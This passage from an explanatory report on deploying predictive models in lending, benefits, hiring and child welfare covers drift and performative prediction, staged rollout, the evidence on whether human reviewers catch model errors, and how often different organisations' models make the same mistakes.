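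Comparing inputs can't show the bank that the same applicants have become riskier. It has to see who repays, which takes time. Suppose a recession doubles the default rate on the bank's approved loans from 2.4% to 4.8%, and the bank takes a year to notice. By then it has made another 8,480 loans under the old threshold. About 200 more of them will default than the bank expected, costing it £1 million.

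Mistaken refusals are harder to detect, because the bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Suppose the model drifts from refusing 10% of applicants who would repay to refusing 20%, while still approving 200 future defaulters. It now refuses 1,840 applicants who would repay, rather than 920. Yet the default rate among approved loans rises only from 2.4% to 2.6%, which looks like ordinary variation. The bank would notice that it was refusing more people, but could easily conclude that its applicants had become riskier. To tell the difference, it would have to keep approving a few applicants at random after launch.

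A benefits agency faces the same gap when it investigates only the claims its model flags. It learns which people it wrongly suspected, but not which errors it missed in the claims that weren't flagged.

### When decisions change the data

The bank's own decisions can also cause drift. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction "performative" if it changes the outcome it predicts. If a bank thinks a borrower is risky, it charges her more interest, and the higher payments make her more likely to default.

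They write D(θ) for the distribution of borrowers and outcomes that results when the bank uses a model with settings θ. When the bank retrains on those outcomes, it chooses new settings:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₜ)

Here Z is one borrower's data and outcome, and ℓ is the loss function. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model again. Repeated retraining settles on such a model if

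ε < γ / β

- ε is the sensitivity of the world to the model. It limits how far the distribution can move, in earth mover's distance, for each unit of change in the settings.
- γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point, at the least. A high value means that one choice of settings is clearly the best.
- β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the settings or the data change.

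In other words, retraining settles if borrowers react weakly enough to changes in the model. If they react too strongly, it may never settle.

Suppose the model is a single number, the predicted default rate for a group of borrowers, and the loss is the squared error. Then γ and β are equal, and the condition is that ε must be below 1. Suppose also that 6% of the group would default at the lowest interest rate, and that each percentage point the bank adds to its prediction raises the interest enough to make another 0.4% of the group default. The bank predicts 6%, and 8.4% default. It retrains and predicts 8.4%, and 9.4% default. The predictions settle at 10%, and 10% of borrowers default. A validator would find the final model perfectly calibrated, although four in every ten defaults happen only because of the higher interest.

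*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) points out that a stable model need not be the best one. The stable model here has an average squared error of 0.09. If the bank had predicted no defaults and charged the lowest rate, fewer people would have defaulted and the error would have been 0.06, though the bank might have lost money, which squared error does not measure. If each percentage point of predicted risk instead made another 1.1% of borrowers default, the predictions would climb to 12.6%, then 19.9%, and keep rising until the bank stopped lending to the group.

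Retraining can overshoot when people react to a model's predictions. Suppose forgers avoid whatever a bank's fraud model looks for, so that the actual share of applications with a certain kind of fake payslip is 22% minus 1.2 times the predicted share. If the bank starts with a prediction of 12%, retraining changes it to 7.6%, then 12.9%, then 6.5%, with wider swings each time. If the bank moves only halfway to each new estimate, its predictions go to 9.8% and then settle at 10%. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a slower form of retraining meant to prevent such jumps, but it would also make the bank slower to react to a recession.

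A test before launch can't measure ε, because nobody has yet acted on the model's predictions. A test after launch may count false alarms as successes. The studies of Epic's second version counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt those orders. Wong and colleagues raise this concern themselves, but found that recorded sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels at all four health systems.

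### Silent running, staged rollout and rollback

Between laboratory testing and a full launch, a deployer can run a model silently, meaning the model scores real cases while the old process makes the decisions. The deployer can then let the model decide a small share of cases, monitor the results, and go back to the old process if they are bad.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it misses | Who is exposed to a faulty model |
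|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Accuracy on current cases, broken data feeds, number of alerts | How staff and applicants react | Nobody |
| Staged rollout | The effects of real decisions | Rare faults and slow outcomes | A share of people that the deployer chooses |
| Live monitoring | Drift after launch | Mistaken refusals, unless some approvals are random | Everyone, until somebody acts |
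| Rollback | Nothing, but it limits the harm | Harm already done | Everyone, until the switch |

Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to at least run Epic's models silently before using them. A silent run costs little and would have exposed the first sepsis model's weakness at Michigan without sending any alerts. A lender would learn less from a silent run, because it would see repayments only from applicants whom the old process approved.

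Staged rollout fills part of that gap. Suppose the lender sends a random 500 of its 10,000 applications to a new model that, unknown to the lender, wrongly refuses 20% of sound applicants instead of 10%. The fault causes about 46 extra mistaken refusals, compared with about 920 if the lender had used the model for every application. But a fault that affects one application in 1,000 has only a 39% chance of appearing among those 500.

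A staged rollout also needs something to compare the model with. According to the Pulitzer Center, Amsterdam's caseworkers reviewed the same applications as Smart Check during the pilot, but Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. If Lighthouse is right, the city gave up its best way to tell whether the model or that summer's applicants had changed.

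Rolling back a model helps only if the old process still exists and is better. If the fault lies in a credit bureau's file, the previous model will receive the same bad data. Amsterdam went back to caseworkers who, according to the city's analysis, also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others. A deployer should decide before launch which results would make it stop using the model, because managers who have spent €500,000 on a model will be tempted to continue for another year.

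### Evidence that would settle the question

So far, a supplier's tests at other hospitals have not reliably predicted how well a model performs in use. Tests on a hospital's own recent patients have been much better at predicting how well the model ranks patients by risk. They are less helpful for predicting how many useless alerts staff will get, and almost no help for predicting whether patients will benefit. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that linked Epic's sepsis model to better outcomes. It reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis in hospital after the alerts began. But it compared the periods before and after the alerts began and used billing codes to identify sepsis, so the odds may have fallen because hospitals started recording milder cases.

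A convincing study would ask deployers to register a forecast before launch, stating the outcome, the threshold, the method of counting and a margin of error. Researchers would follow every deployment, including those abandoned, since suppliers and hospitals have little reason to publish failures. Where ethical, they would hide the model's output in a random share of cases to learn what happens when nobody acts on it. They would count deaths, debts and lost homes as well as correct predictions.

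Nobody has published a count of how often live results in lending, hiring or public benefits fall within the range deployers predicted before launch. Suppose 100 deployers each gave a range they were 95% sure would contain the live result. If about 95 were right, a regulator could rely heavily on a safety case written before launch, but if only 60 were right, it would make more sense to license a model for a small share of cases and a few months at a time.

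## Do human reviewers catch the errors?

Even a model that does well in every test will make mistakes in use, and most governance schemes rely on a person to catch them. That person may be a loan officer who approves each decision before it takes effect, an auditor who checks a sample afterwards, or a manager who watches the overall results and can switch the system off. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls a person who approves each decision "in the loop", one who monitors the system and steps in on exceptions "on the loop", and one who sets goals and reviews overall results "over the loop".

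Loan officers, auditors and managers can catch different errors. If a woman's credit limit is missing from her file, a loan officer can stop the bank from refusing her because of it. An auditor may find the mistake only after she has lost the flat she wanted to rent. A manager will probably never hear of her, because one wrong refusal barely changes a monthly total, but can stop a fault that is causing hundreds of wrong refusals a day.

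### Finding 20 errors among 2,000 decisions

Suppose a benefits agency's model makes 2,000 decisions a day and 1% of them are wrong. If staff spend 30 seconds reviewing each decision, the work takes nearly 17 hours a day, which is more than two full-time jobs. Each reviewer would encounter one of the 20 errors about every 50 minutes.

Reviewers also overturn correct decisions. If they catch half of the 20 errors but wrongly overturn 2% of the 1,980 correct decisions, they fix 10 mistakes and make about 40 new ones. The agency ends the day with about 50 wrong decisions instead of 20. At that catch rate, review reduces errors only if they overturn fewer than about one correct decision in 200.

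The agency could use the same 17 hours to study 100 cases for ten minutes each. A random 100 would contain one error on average, and on 37% of days it would contain none. The agency would find many more errors if it could pick out the cases most likely to be wrong. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) ranked hiring decisions by a measure of bias and found that the top 5% included 55% of the candidates whom bias had harmed, compared with 6% in a random selection. The last row of the table assumes that a ranking would work equally well for the agency.

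| Method | Cases a day | Time per case | Errors among those cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 2,000 | 30 seconds | 20 |
| Random sample | 100 | 10 minutes | 1 |
| Targeted sample | 100 | 10 minutes | 11 |

However, a ranking finds only the kind of error it was designed to find. One designed to detect bias could easily miss a broken data feed, so the agency would still need some random checks.

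### People and models together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured how well people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together performed. It expressed each difference in performance as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

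People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both where people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone where the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

In one set of experiments, adding human judgement to an AI's made decisions less accurate on one task and more accurate on another. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This is a problem for governance, because organisations have most reason to adopt a model where it is more accurate than their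 staff, and there the staff may be less able to tell when it is wrong.

Studies of generative AI show the same pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to gather 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 results allowed the second comparison.

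These averages don't directly measure how many errors reviewers catch. As in the benefits agency, a reviewer may catch half of a model's mistakes and still make the final decisions less accurate than the model's own by overruling the model when it is right.

### Reviewing a biased model

Researchers at the European Commission tested more directly whether professionals resist a model's bias. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2023), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose one applicant for a job or loan from each of 12 pairs. Some participants had no model, some had a model that ignored gender and nationality, and some had one that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of model they had and that the one favouring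 men and Germans could lead them to discriminate.

The participants were as willing to follow the discriminatory model as the fair one. Without a model they somewhat favoured women. The fair model removed that preference, and the discriminatory one turned it into a bias against women. The participants often overruled both models, but this didn't protect the people the discriminatory model treated unfairly. Even when a model's output clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time.

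Participants in the experiment had little reason to behave differently, because they earned more by choosing applicants who performed well, and the discriminatory model predicted performance more accurately. Real employers often create similar incentives. In interviews afterwards, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness.

Other studies differ on how much people defer to AI. *BiasLab* (2026) describes an experiment in which people advised by a racially biased AI chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time, while people without AI chose candidates from each group equally often. By contrast, *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that recruiters on a Danish job portal chose more fairly between men and women than the AI whose shortlists they were given. On a scale where higher is fairer, the AI's shortlists scored at most 0.70,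 recruiters' choices from them 0.79, and recruiters' own searches 0.81.

Experts can also take little notice of a model. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective US university. They built two equally accurate models, which put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, and randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw. A higher score did not noticeably raise an applicant's chance of admission. This protected applicants from the arbitrary choice of model, but it doesn't show that the officers could tell a good score from a bad one, because they may have given the scores little weight.

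### When overruling the model helps

The best field evidence on how reviewers handle wrong scores comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Hotline staff there decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a machine-learning tool has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20, and they have needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss the highest-risk cases. The county later discovered that the fault had wrongly set some of the tool's inputs to zero, so staff had sometimes seen the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and checked what staff had done, using data on 11,802 reports from before and after the launch.

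Staff often corrected scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, but only about 30% of the rest. Their extra investigations were worthwhile, because more than half of the underrated cases they investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others.

Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all the reports that the tool placed in the highest-risk group, and still investigated 57% of those that didn't belong there. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, so the study provides little evidence of how staff would cope with a severe fault.

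Two randomised trials elsewhere found that a score can help while staff keep the final say:

- Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, studied 4,681 cases in which teams of social workers either could or could not consult a risk score. Hospital admissions for injury were 21% lower among children whose teams had access to it, although the teams investigated no more families overall. There was no group in which the algorithm decided alone, but Grimon and Mills estimate that it would have done worse than the teams that used it.
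- Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied 4,752 referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors who saw a score directed more services and foster-care placements to the children at highest predicted risk, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment.

Neither trial gave staff deliberately wrong scores. The benefits may have come from the score drawing attention to neglected cases rather than from staff correcting the score.

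In lending, too, a few well-chosen corrections seem to help more than frequent disagreement. In the Arizona State University interview *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Tian Lu describes a field experiment in which loan officers improved on an accurate model by overruling it when its reasons seemed inconsistent. They refused fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones, but decisions got worse when officers disagreed with the model too often. The interview gives no effect sizes.

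Overrides can do harm when reviewers act on a preference and have no additional knowledge. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cites a study of 15 service-sector firms in which managers who overrode a hiring test's recommendations more often tended to hire worse workers. Lee and colleagues cite research on bail in Kentucky, where judges overrode the recommended default with a harsher decision more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants.

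### Green's objection

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. The rules assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but Green says the evidence suggests they usually can't. Having a reviewer makes a poor system look acceptable, so an agency may adopt a model that nobody would trust on its own. When the model harms someone, the agency and the provider can blame the employee who approved the decision.

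For example, the benefits agency's managers could tell parliament that a person checks every case, without mentioning that each check takes 30 seconds. If a family wrongly lost its benefits, the official record would name the caseworker who clicked "approve", not the manager who set her workload.

Green proposes that an agency first justify using the algorithm at all and give evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

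The best reply to Green is that Allegheny's staff corrected many wrong scores, so removing them would have left more children at risk. Applicants also want a person involved. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) found in an experiment that job seekers were about 29 percentage points more likely to choose a hiring process if a person made the decision after seeing AI suggestions than if AI decided alone. But that preference can also support Green's case, because a reviewer who doesn't catch errors gives applicants false comfort.

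Green is right that an agency should have to show that human review works before relying on it. Allegheny shows that review can work, but not that it will work at an agency whose staff have less time or information. An agency could test its reviewers by adding 50 cases with known errors to their queue and stopping the resulting decisions before they affect anyone. If the reviewers caught 25, the agency could be fairly confident that their true catch rate was between 36% and 64%. It could then decide whether the model was safe enough with reviewers who catch that share of errors, and would find it harder to blame an individual reviewer for missing a case.

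### What helps reviewers

*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* concludes that human reviewers offer little protection unless they have the time, authority and information to correct the system. The evidence is stronger for some of these conditions than for others.

Reviewers may have too little time to catch errors. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles, attorneys spend about four minutes checking whether a debt collector has met more than a dozen legal requirements before the court rules against a debtor who hasn't responded. The collectors' filings average about 55 pages. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examined 92 requests for these judgments. Six had defects serious enough to require rejection, but the court had rejected none of them. The attorneys were reviewing legal documents rather than a model's output,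 but the task is similar.

The researchers then gave 66 law students a checklist and up to ten minutes per case. The students caught 8 of 11 serious defects without AI help, and 9 of 11 with an AI assistant that quoted the relevant passages. With the assistant, they were also 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took 26% less time. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that students working without it avoided. More time probably helped, but the checklist may have helped as much, and the experiment did not test time separately.

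Of the factors that may help reviewers catch errors, **independent information** has the strongest evidence. Allegheny's staff could check the score against the original records and what the caller had said. A loan officer who sees only the bureau file that misled the model has nothing comparable to check. De-Arteaga and colleagues think access to this information was a key reason for the Allegheny staff's success, along with having time and having done the job before the tool arrived. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which contextual information improved professional radiologists' performance on average, but AI predictions did not.

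Explanations of the model's reasoning are a weaker substitute. They made no significant difference in the 2024 review of experiments, but were associated with larger gains over people working alone in the 2026 one. Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?* reports a field experiment at an Asian microloan company in which staff made much better decisions when they had both explanations and plenty of information about the applicant.

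**Authority.** Reviewers can't correct errors without the power to change a decision, but the studies don't show how much authority they should have. Allegheny's staff overruled many high scores even though they needed a supervisor's approval. The worse hires at the 15 firms suggest that unlimited discretion can make decisions worse, so a sensible rule might let staff overrule the model freely but require them to record a reason.

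Feedback may help reviewers catch errors, but there is little evidence that it does. The professionals in the European Commission's study said they couldn't judge their own decisions or the model's because they never learned the results. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that researchers have paid too little attention to how people learn while working with AI. Lenders could give their officers feedback on results only for approved loans.

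Even with all four, a reviewer's attention may fade as the model improves. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a formal model in which better AI gives people less reason to try, so a more accurate system can lead to worse decisions overall. If the benefits agency cut its error rate from 1% to 0.1%, a reviewer working at the same speed would see an error less than once every eight hours.

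### One reviewer and a fault shared by many organisations

In the earlier example, five lenders with a shared fault all refuse the same 184 sound applicants each year, which is between three and four a week at each bank. An officer who reviewed them might notice that credit limits were often missing, but would see only her own bank's cases. An applicant's credit file may show that she has applied elsewhere, but not why the other banks refused her.

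Officers can still reduce the harm without knowing how far it has spread. If the officers at each bank independently catch half of these mistakes, all five banks will miss the same person one time in 32, and about six people will be refused everywhere instead of 184. But if all the officers rely on the same faulty bureau file, they will tend to miss the same people, and in the worst case 92 would still be refused everywhere.

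Correcting individual errors doesn't repair the fault that caused them. Allegheny's staff corrected many wrong scores, apparently without realising that the software was broken. Good corrections can also hide a fault by keeping the final results normal. The banks could make the pattern visible by recording why officers overrule the model and sending those records to the bureau or a regulator. Three or four missing credit limits a week at one bank might look like clerical errors, but about 18 a week across five banks, all involving the same card issuer, would give the bureau or regulator a reason to call the issuer.

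## Do different organisations' models make the same mistakes?

If five banks' models wrongly reject the same people, those people gain little by trying another of these banks, and even careful loan officers can only partly reduce the harm. Since 2022, researchers have measured how often different models make the same mistakes, mostly in speech, images, exam questions and hiring.

### Measuring shared error

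The usual method is to count the people whom every system gets wrong and compare that with the number one would expect if the systems' errors were unrelated. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, express the comparison as a ratio:

H = (share of people whom all k systems fail) / (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ)

Each f is one system's failure rate. Suppose 1,000 sound applicants apply to three banks, which wrongly refuse 10%, 12% and 15% of them. If the errors are unrelated, about two people would be refused by all three banks (0.10 × 0.12 × 0.15 = 0.18%). If all three actually refuse the same 18 people (1.8%), H is 10.

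A regulator needs to know how many people are wrongly refused by every organisation, as well as the ratio H, because H can rise while that number falls. If two banks use identical models that wrongly refuse 10% of creditworthy applicants, H is 10. If the shared model improves until it wrongly refuses only 1%, H rises to 100, although the number of people wrongly refused by both banks has fallen by 90%.

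### Shared data and shared base models

To test whether sharing parts causes models to share failures, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues trained models with and without shared parts. One experiment used 1,000 German loan records. One model predicted whether a loan was good or bad, and another predicted whether it was for more than 2,000. A second experiment used US census records covering 3.6 million people, with models that predicted employment, income and health insurance. The researchers trained all the models on the same people's records in one version, and each model on different people from the same source in the other. They tried four kinds of learning method and ran each comparison 25 times at every sample size.

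Models trained on data about the same people were generally more likely than other models to make mistakes about the same people, although the error rates were almost identical. The effect disappeared or reversed in some comparisons, and it shrank as the samples grew. It was also stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that only compares groups could miss it.

Results were mixed for shared base models, which are large general-purpose models that developers adapt to particular tasks. In tests on photographs of celebrities, models adapted from the same base shared fewer failures than models trained from scratch, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. In tests on text, leaving the base unchanged and training only a small classifier on top led to the most shared failures. But a method that changed only 0.08% of the base led to about as many shared failures as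 one that adjusted all of it. A regulator therefore can't tell how many mistakes two lenders share by checking whether their suppliers started from the same base.

### Commercial systems

Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, made the same comparison for commercial systems from companies such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. They compared three companies' systems on each of 11 datasets with known answers. The table shows five of these datasets, and its last two columns are calculated from the published error rates.

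| Task and dataset | Error rates of the three systems | All three wrong | Expected if unrelated | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken commands (DIGIT) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 12.9% | 2.7% | 5 |
| Spoken commands (FLUENT) | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 1.0% | 0.004% | about 260 |
| Emotion in faces (FER+) | 15.6%, 31.6%, 32.3% | 6.6% | 1.6% | 4 |
| Opinion in text (WAIMAI) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 6.5% | 0.3% | 22 |
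| Opinion in text (IMDB) | 13.6%, 21.9%, 48.4% | 4.3% | 1.4% | 3 |

On all 11 datasets, the systems failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. FLUENT has by far the highest ratio in the table because its three systems are so accurate, but all three fail on only 1% of its recordings.

Improving one system did little to help the people whom every system failed. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's error rate on the WAIMAI dataset fell by 2.5 percentage points. Among the texts that both rivals got wrong, Amazon's system corrected 78 of its errors but made 78 new ones, so the number of texts that all three systems got wrong didn't change. Across all the improvements that Toups and colleagues studied, cases that the other two systems got wrong made up 27% of the errors the improving system could have fixed, but only 10% of its gains.

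Systems may fail on the same cases because those cases are hard. Ten people labelled each face in FER+, and the systems were more likely to fail together on faces the labellers disagreed about. But they also failed together on some faces that nearly all the labellers agreed on. For difficulty alone to explain the results, about a quarter of all cases would have to be roughly three and a half times as hard as average, which Toups and colleagues consider extreme.

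On 656 images of skin lesions, two dermatologists' mistakes overlapped more than two models' did, but the models' overlap depended on skin colour. For the darkest skin, both models failed on the same image 8.2 percentage points more often than they would if their errors were independent, and for the lightest skin 1.5 points less often. The dermatologists showed no such difference. Replacing staff with models may therefore reduce shared errors overall but concentrate them on one group.

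### Better language models agree more when they are wrong

Banks and employers increasingly use language models to read documents and rank applicants. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared several hundred language models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one leaderboard and 60% on the other. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have matched 13% and 33% of the time.

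When two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company. More accurate models also agreed more often when wrong, even after adjusting for shared companies and designs. This trend is worrying if it continues, because firms that each buy the best model available would share more of their remaining mistakes. But there is a less worrying explanation for part of it. Strong models get the easy questions right, so the questions they get wrong are those with one tempting wrong answer or a faulty answer key.

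Models can also give matching answers because they share a guessing habit, such as choosing the first option when unsure. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) allowed for this by shuffling each model's wrong answers to estimate how many matches such habits would produce. On 46 difficult science questions, four models from two companies all got the same six wrong. The results suggested that models shared some confident errors, but one comparison used only 12 questions and wasn't statistically significant.

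Choosing a model from a different company may help less than one would expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the chance that two models are both wrong as

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The study tested 15 models on true and false statements, using simple classifiers to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one reduced ρ from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another kind of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

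The formula shows why. If two banks each wrongly refuse 10% of sound applicants and ρ is 0.36, 4.2% of sound applicants are refused by both. Reducing ρ to 0.26 lowers this to 3.3%. But if the second bank can only get that lower correlation by using a model that wrongly refuses 15% of sound applicants, the share refused by both is 4.3%, and using a different model has not helped its applicants.

### Hiring

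The best field evidence comes from Bommasani and colleagues' 2026 hiring study, which analysed data from the screening company pymetrics. The data cover 3.4 million people who applied for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games, and a model for each position recommended or rejected them based on how they played.

Among the 35,712 people who applied for exactly four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If the decisions had been unrelated, about 3% would have got none, given the average rejection rate of 41.8%. Of those who applied for ten positions, 4% got none, but only 522 people applied for that many. Different employers seldom used exactly the same model. More often, their decisions were linked because pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days, so one poor performance could affect applications for most of a year.

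The researchers also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models, and even the least successful applicant got 52 recommendations. But when the researchers limited each person to positions that similar applicants had tried, people had to apply to 25 positions before fewer than one in 1,000 got no recommendation. If the models' decisions had been unrelated, ten applications would have been enough.

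The comparison was with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. The pattern of rejections was close to what would be expected if each company had decided independently. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers had made the invented applicants about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so employers who judged them separately and well would still often reject the same people. The pymetrics data include no independent measure of ability, so they show that the models agreed but not how often the models were wrong.

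Kim and colleagues rated some of the applications in their simulated job market by hand, which gave them a measure of applicant quality. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model and interviewed their top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interview. The figure would have been 0.3% with random decisions and 75% with a single shared model. Firms hired the best people when they used the newest models from different companies, even though those models shared more errors than randomly chosen ones. Firms made the worst hires when they all used the same model, as Kleinberg and Raghavan's theory would suggest. However, the applicants who were hired got jobs they liked better, because they had more offers to choose from.

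### How the baseline changes the answer

All these comparisons depend on what counts as independent. Suppose five banks each wrongly refuse 10% of sound applicants, and a quarter of those applicants have files that are hard to judge. Each bank refuses 31% of the hard cases and 3% of the easy ones, and within each group the banks' errors are unrelated. The share of sound applicants refused by all five is then 0.25 × 0.31⁵ + 0.75 × 0.03⁵, or about 0.07%. Out of 9,200 people that is six or seven, about 70 times as many as under the simple baseline of 0.1⁵. A researcher would report strong monoculture if they ignored difficulty and none if they allowed for it.

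Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, show that this happens with real data. Nikhil Garg had also worked on the 2025 study of language models, and the new paper reanalyses questions from the same two leaderboards. It uses a formula that psychologists developed for exams:

P(correct) = Φ(aθ + d)

θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the question is, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Φ converts the result to a probability. The models' errors appeared strongly correlated when Jo and colleagues left out d, but including it removed most of the correlation and made it slightly negative for some pairs of models.

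The estimated correlation between models' errors also depends on which models are included, because researchers have to estimate a question's difficulty from how many models get it wrong. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the errors appeared almost unrelated, since any question that all the models got wrong looked hard. Adding other companies' models revealed that some of these questions were hard only for OpenAI's, and the estimated correlation rose. The same thing happened with 40 similar models that predicted people's incomes from census data. Shared errors can therefore be hardest to detect when they are most widespread among the models studied.

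Jo and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain any pattern of agreement as independent, so a better formula can't settle whether models agree independently. They advise researchers to decide beforehand what the baseline should explain, include a varied set of models, and check whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable choices. On one leaderboard, the models clustered by developer rather than by the subjects they were good at, so the researchers conclude that there is some monoculture. They couldn't tell on the other leaderboard, where the models were less varied.

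For regulators, the choice of baseline depends on why they are asking. A missing credit limit makes an applicant "hard" for every bank that reads the same file. A baseline that allows for difficulty would treat her five refusals as expected, although they have a common cause that someone could fix. The regulator could avoid much of this problem by asking the banks to rerun their decisions with the missing limits filled in. If the number of sound applicants refused everywhere fell from 184 to almost none, the regulator would have found the cause without having to agree on a baseline.

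### Remedies and their costs

Banks can reduce the chance that all their models fail the same person by training them on different data. If each bank uses a separate, representative sample, and each model has a probability q of failing a given person, the probability that all k models fail her is qᵏ. Five banks would then need five times as much data in total, or have to accept less accurate models. Samples also have to be large to include small groups. For a 99% chance of including at least one person from a group that makes up one in 1,000 of the population, a sample needs about 4,600 people, and for a 99.9% chance, about 6,900. Separate samples also don't help if every record comes from a bureau that mishandles the same field.

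**Fresh randomness.** Banks with only one dataset between them can use the method of Cohen and colleagues, retraining on the same data with new random choices. Its guarantee applies to people whom a single run would misjudge less than half the time:

P(all k models fail her) ≤ (2q + √ρ)ᵏ

In this formula, ρ measures instability. It is an upper limit on how often the learning method would change its answer about a person if the training sample changed but the random choices stayed the same. The guarantee holds for at least a share 1 − √ρ of possible samples. If q is 10%, ρ is 1% and there are five banks, the chance that all five fail her is at most 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, for at least 90% of samples. That limit is much lower than the 10% chance with five copies of one model, but much higher than the chance if each bank used a separate sample.

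The data needed for such stability grow roughly with 1/ρ², which is 10,000 in this example, whereas separate samples for five banks require only five times as much data as a single sample. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend splitting the data unless an organisation needs the stability for another reason. Their main text contains proofs but no experiments, so the method's value for real loan data is unknown.

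Combining models worked well in the simulations in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, where the models' errors were unrelated. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested a majority vote of 15 real language models on legal questions. The vote was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, so they often outvoted the ones that were right. The comparison slightly understates the value of voting, because finding the best model requires testing them all on questions with known answers.

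**Randomisation near the threshold.** Of the 200 applicants whose estimated risk is between 12% and 14%, 174 would repay. A lottery that gives half of them a loan would, on average, select 87 who repay and 13 who default. The banks earn £500 from each good customer and lose £5,000 on each default, so the lottery would cost them about £21,500, or roughly £250 for each borrower who repays. It could help an applicant whose estimated risk rises from 7% to 13% because of an error in their file, but not one whose estimate rises to 30%. It may also be hard to defend in public. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) notes that people remain sceptical of deliberate randomness in decisions, even though many researchers favour it.

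### From agreement to harm

None of these studies followed people to see whether shared errors left them worse off. Toups and colleagues counted real mistakes by commercial systems, but a misheard spoken command may delay someone by only a few seconds. The pymetrics data cover decisions that mattered far more, but they don't show which rejected applicants would have done the job well, whether the employers followed the recommendations, or how long anyone stayed unemployed. The German loan records come closest to the five banks, but they involved two prediction tasks on one old dataset and no competing lenders.

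A regulator would need several kinds of records to get from agreement to harm:

| Question | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Do the systems reject the same people? | Decisions by different organisations, linked by a code for each person |
| Are they wrong to do so? | Results for some rejected people whom the organisations accept at random |
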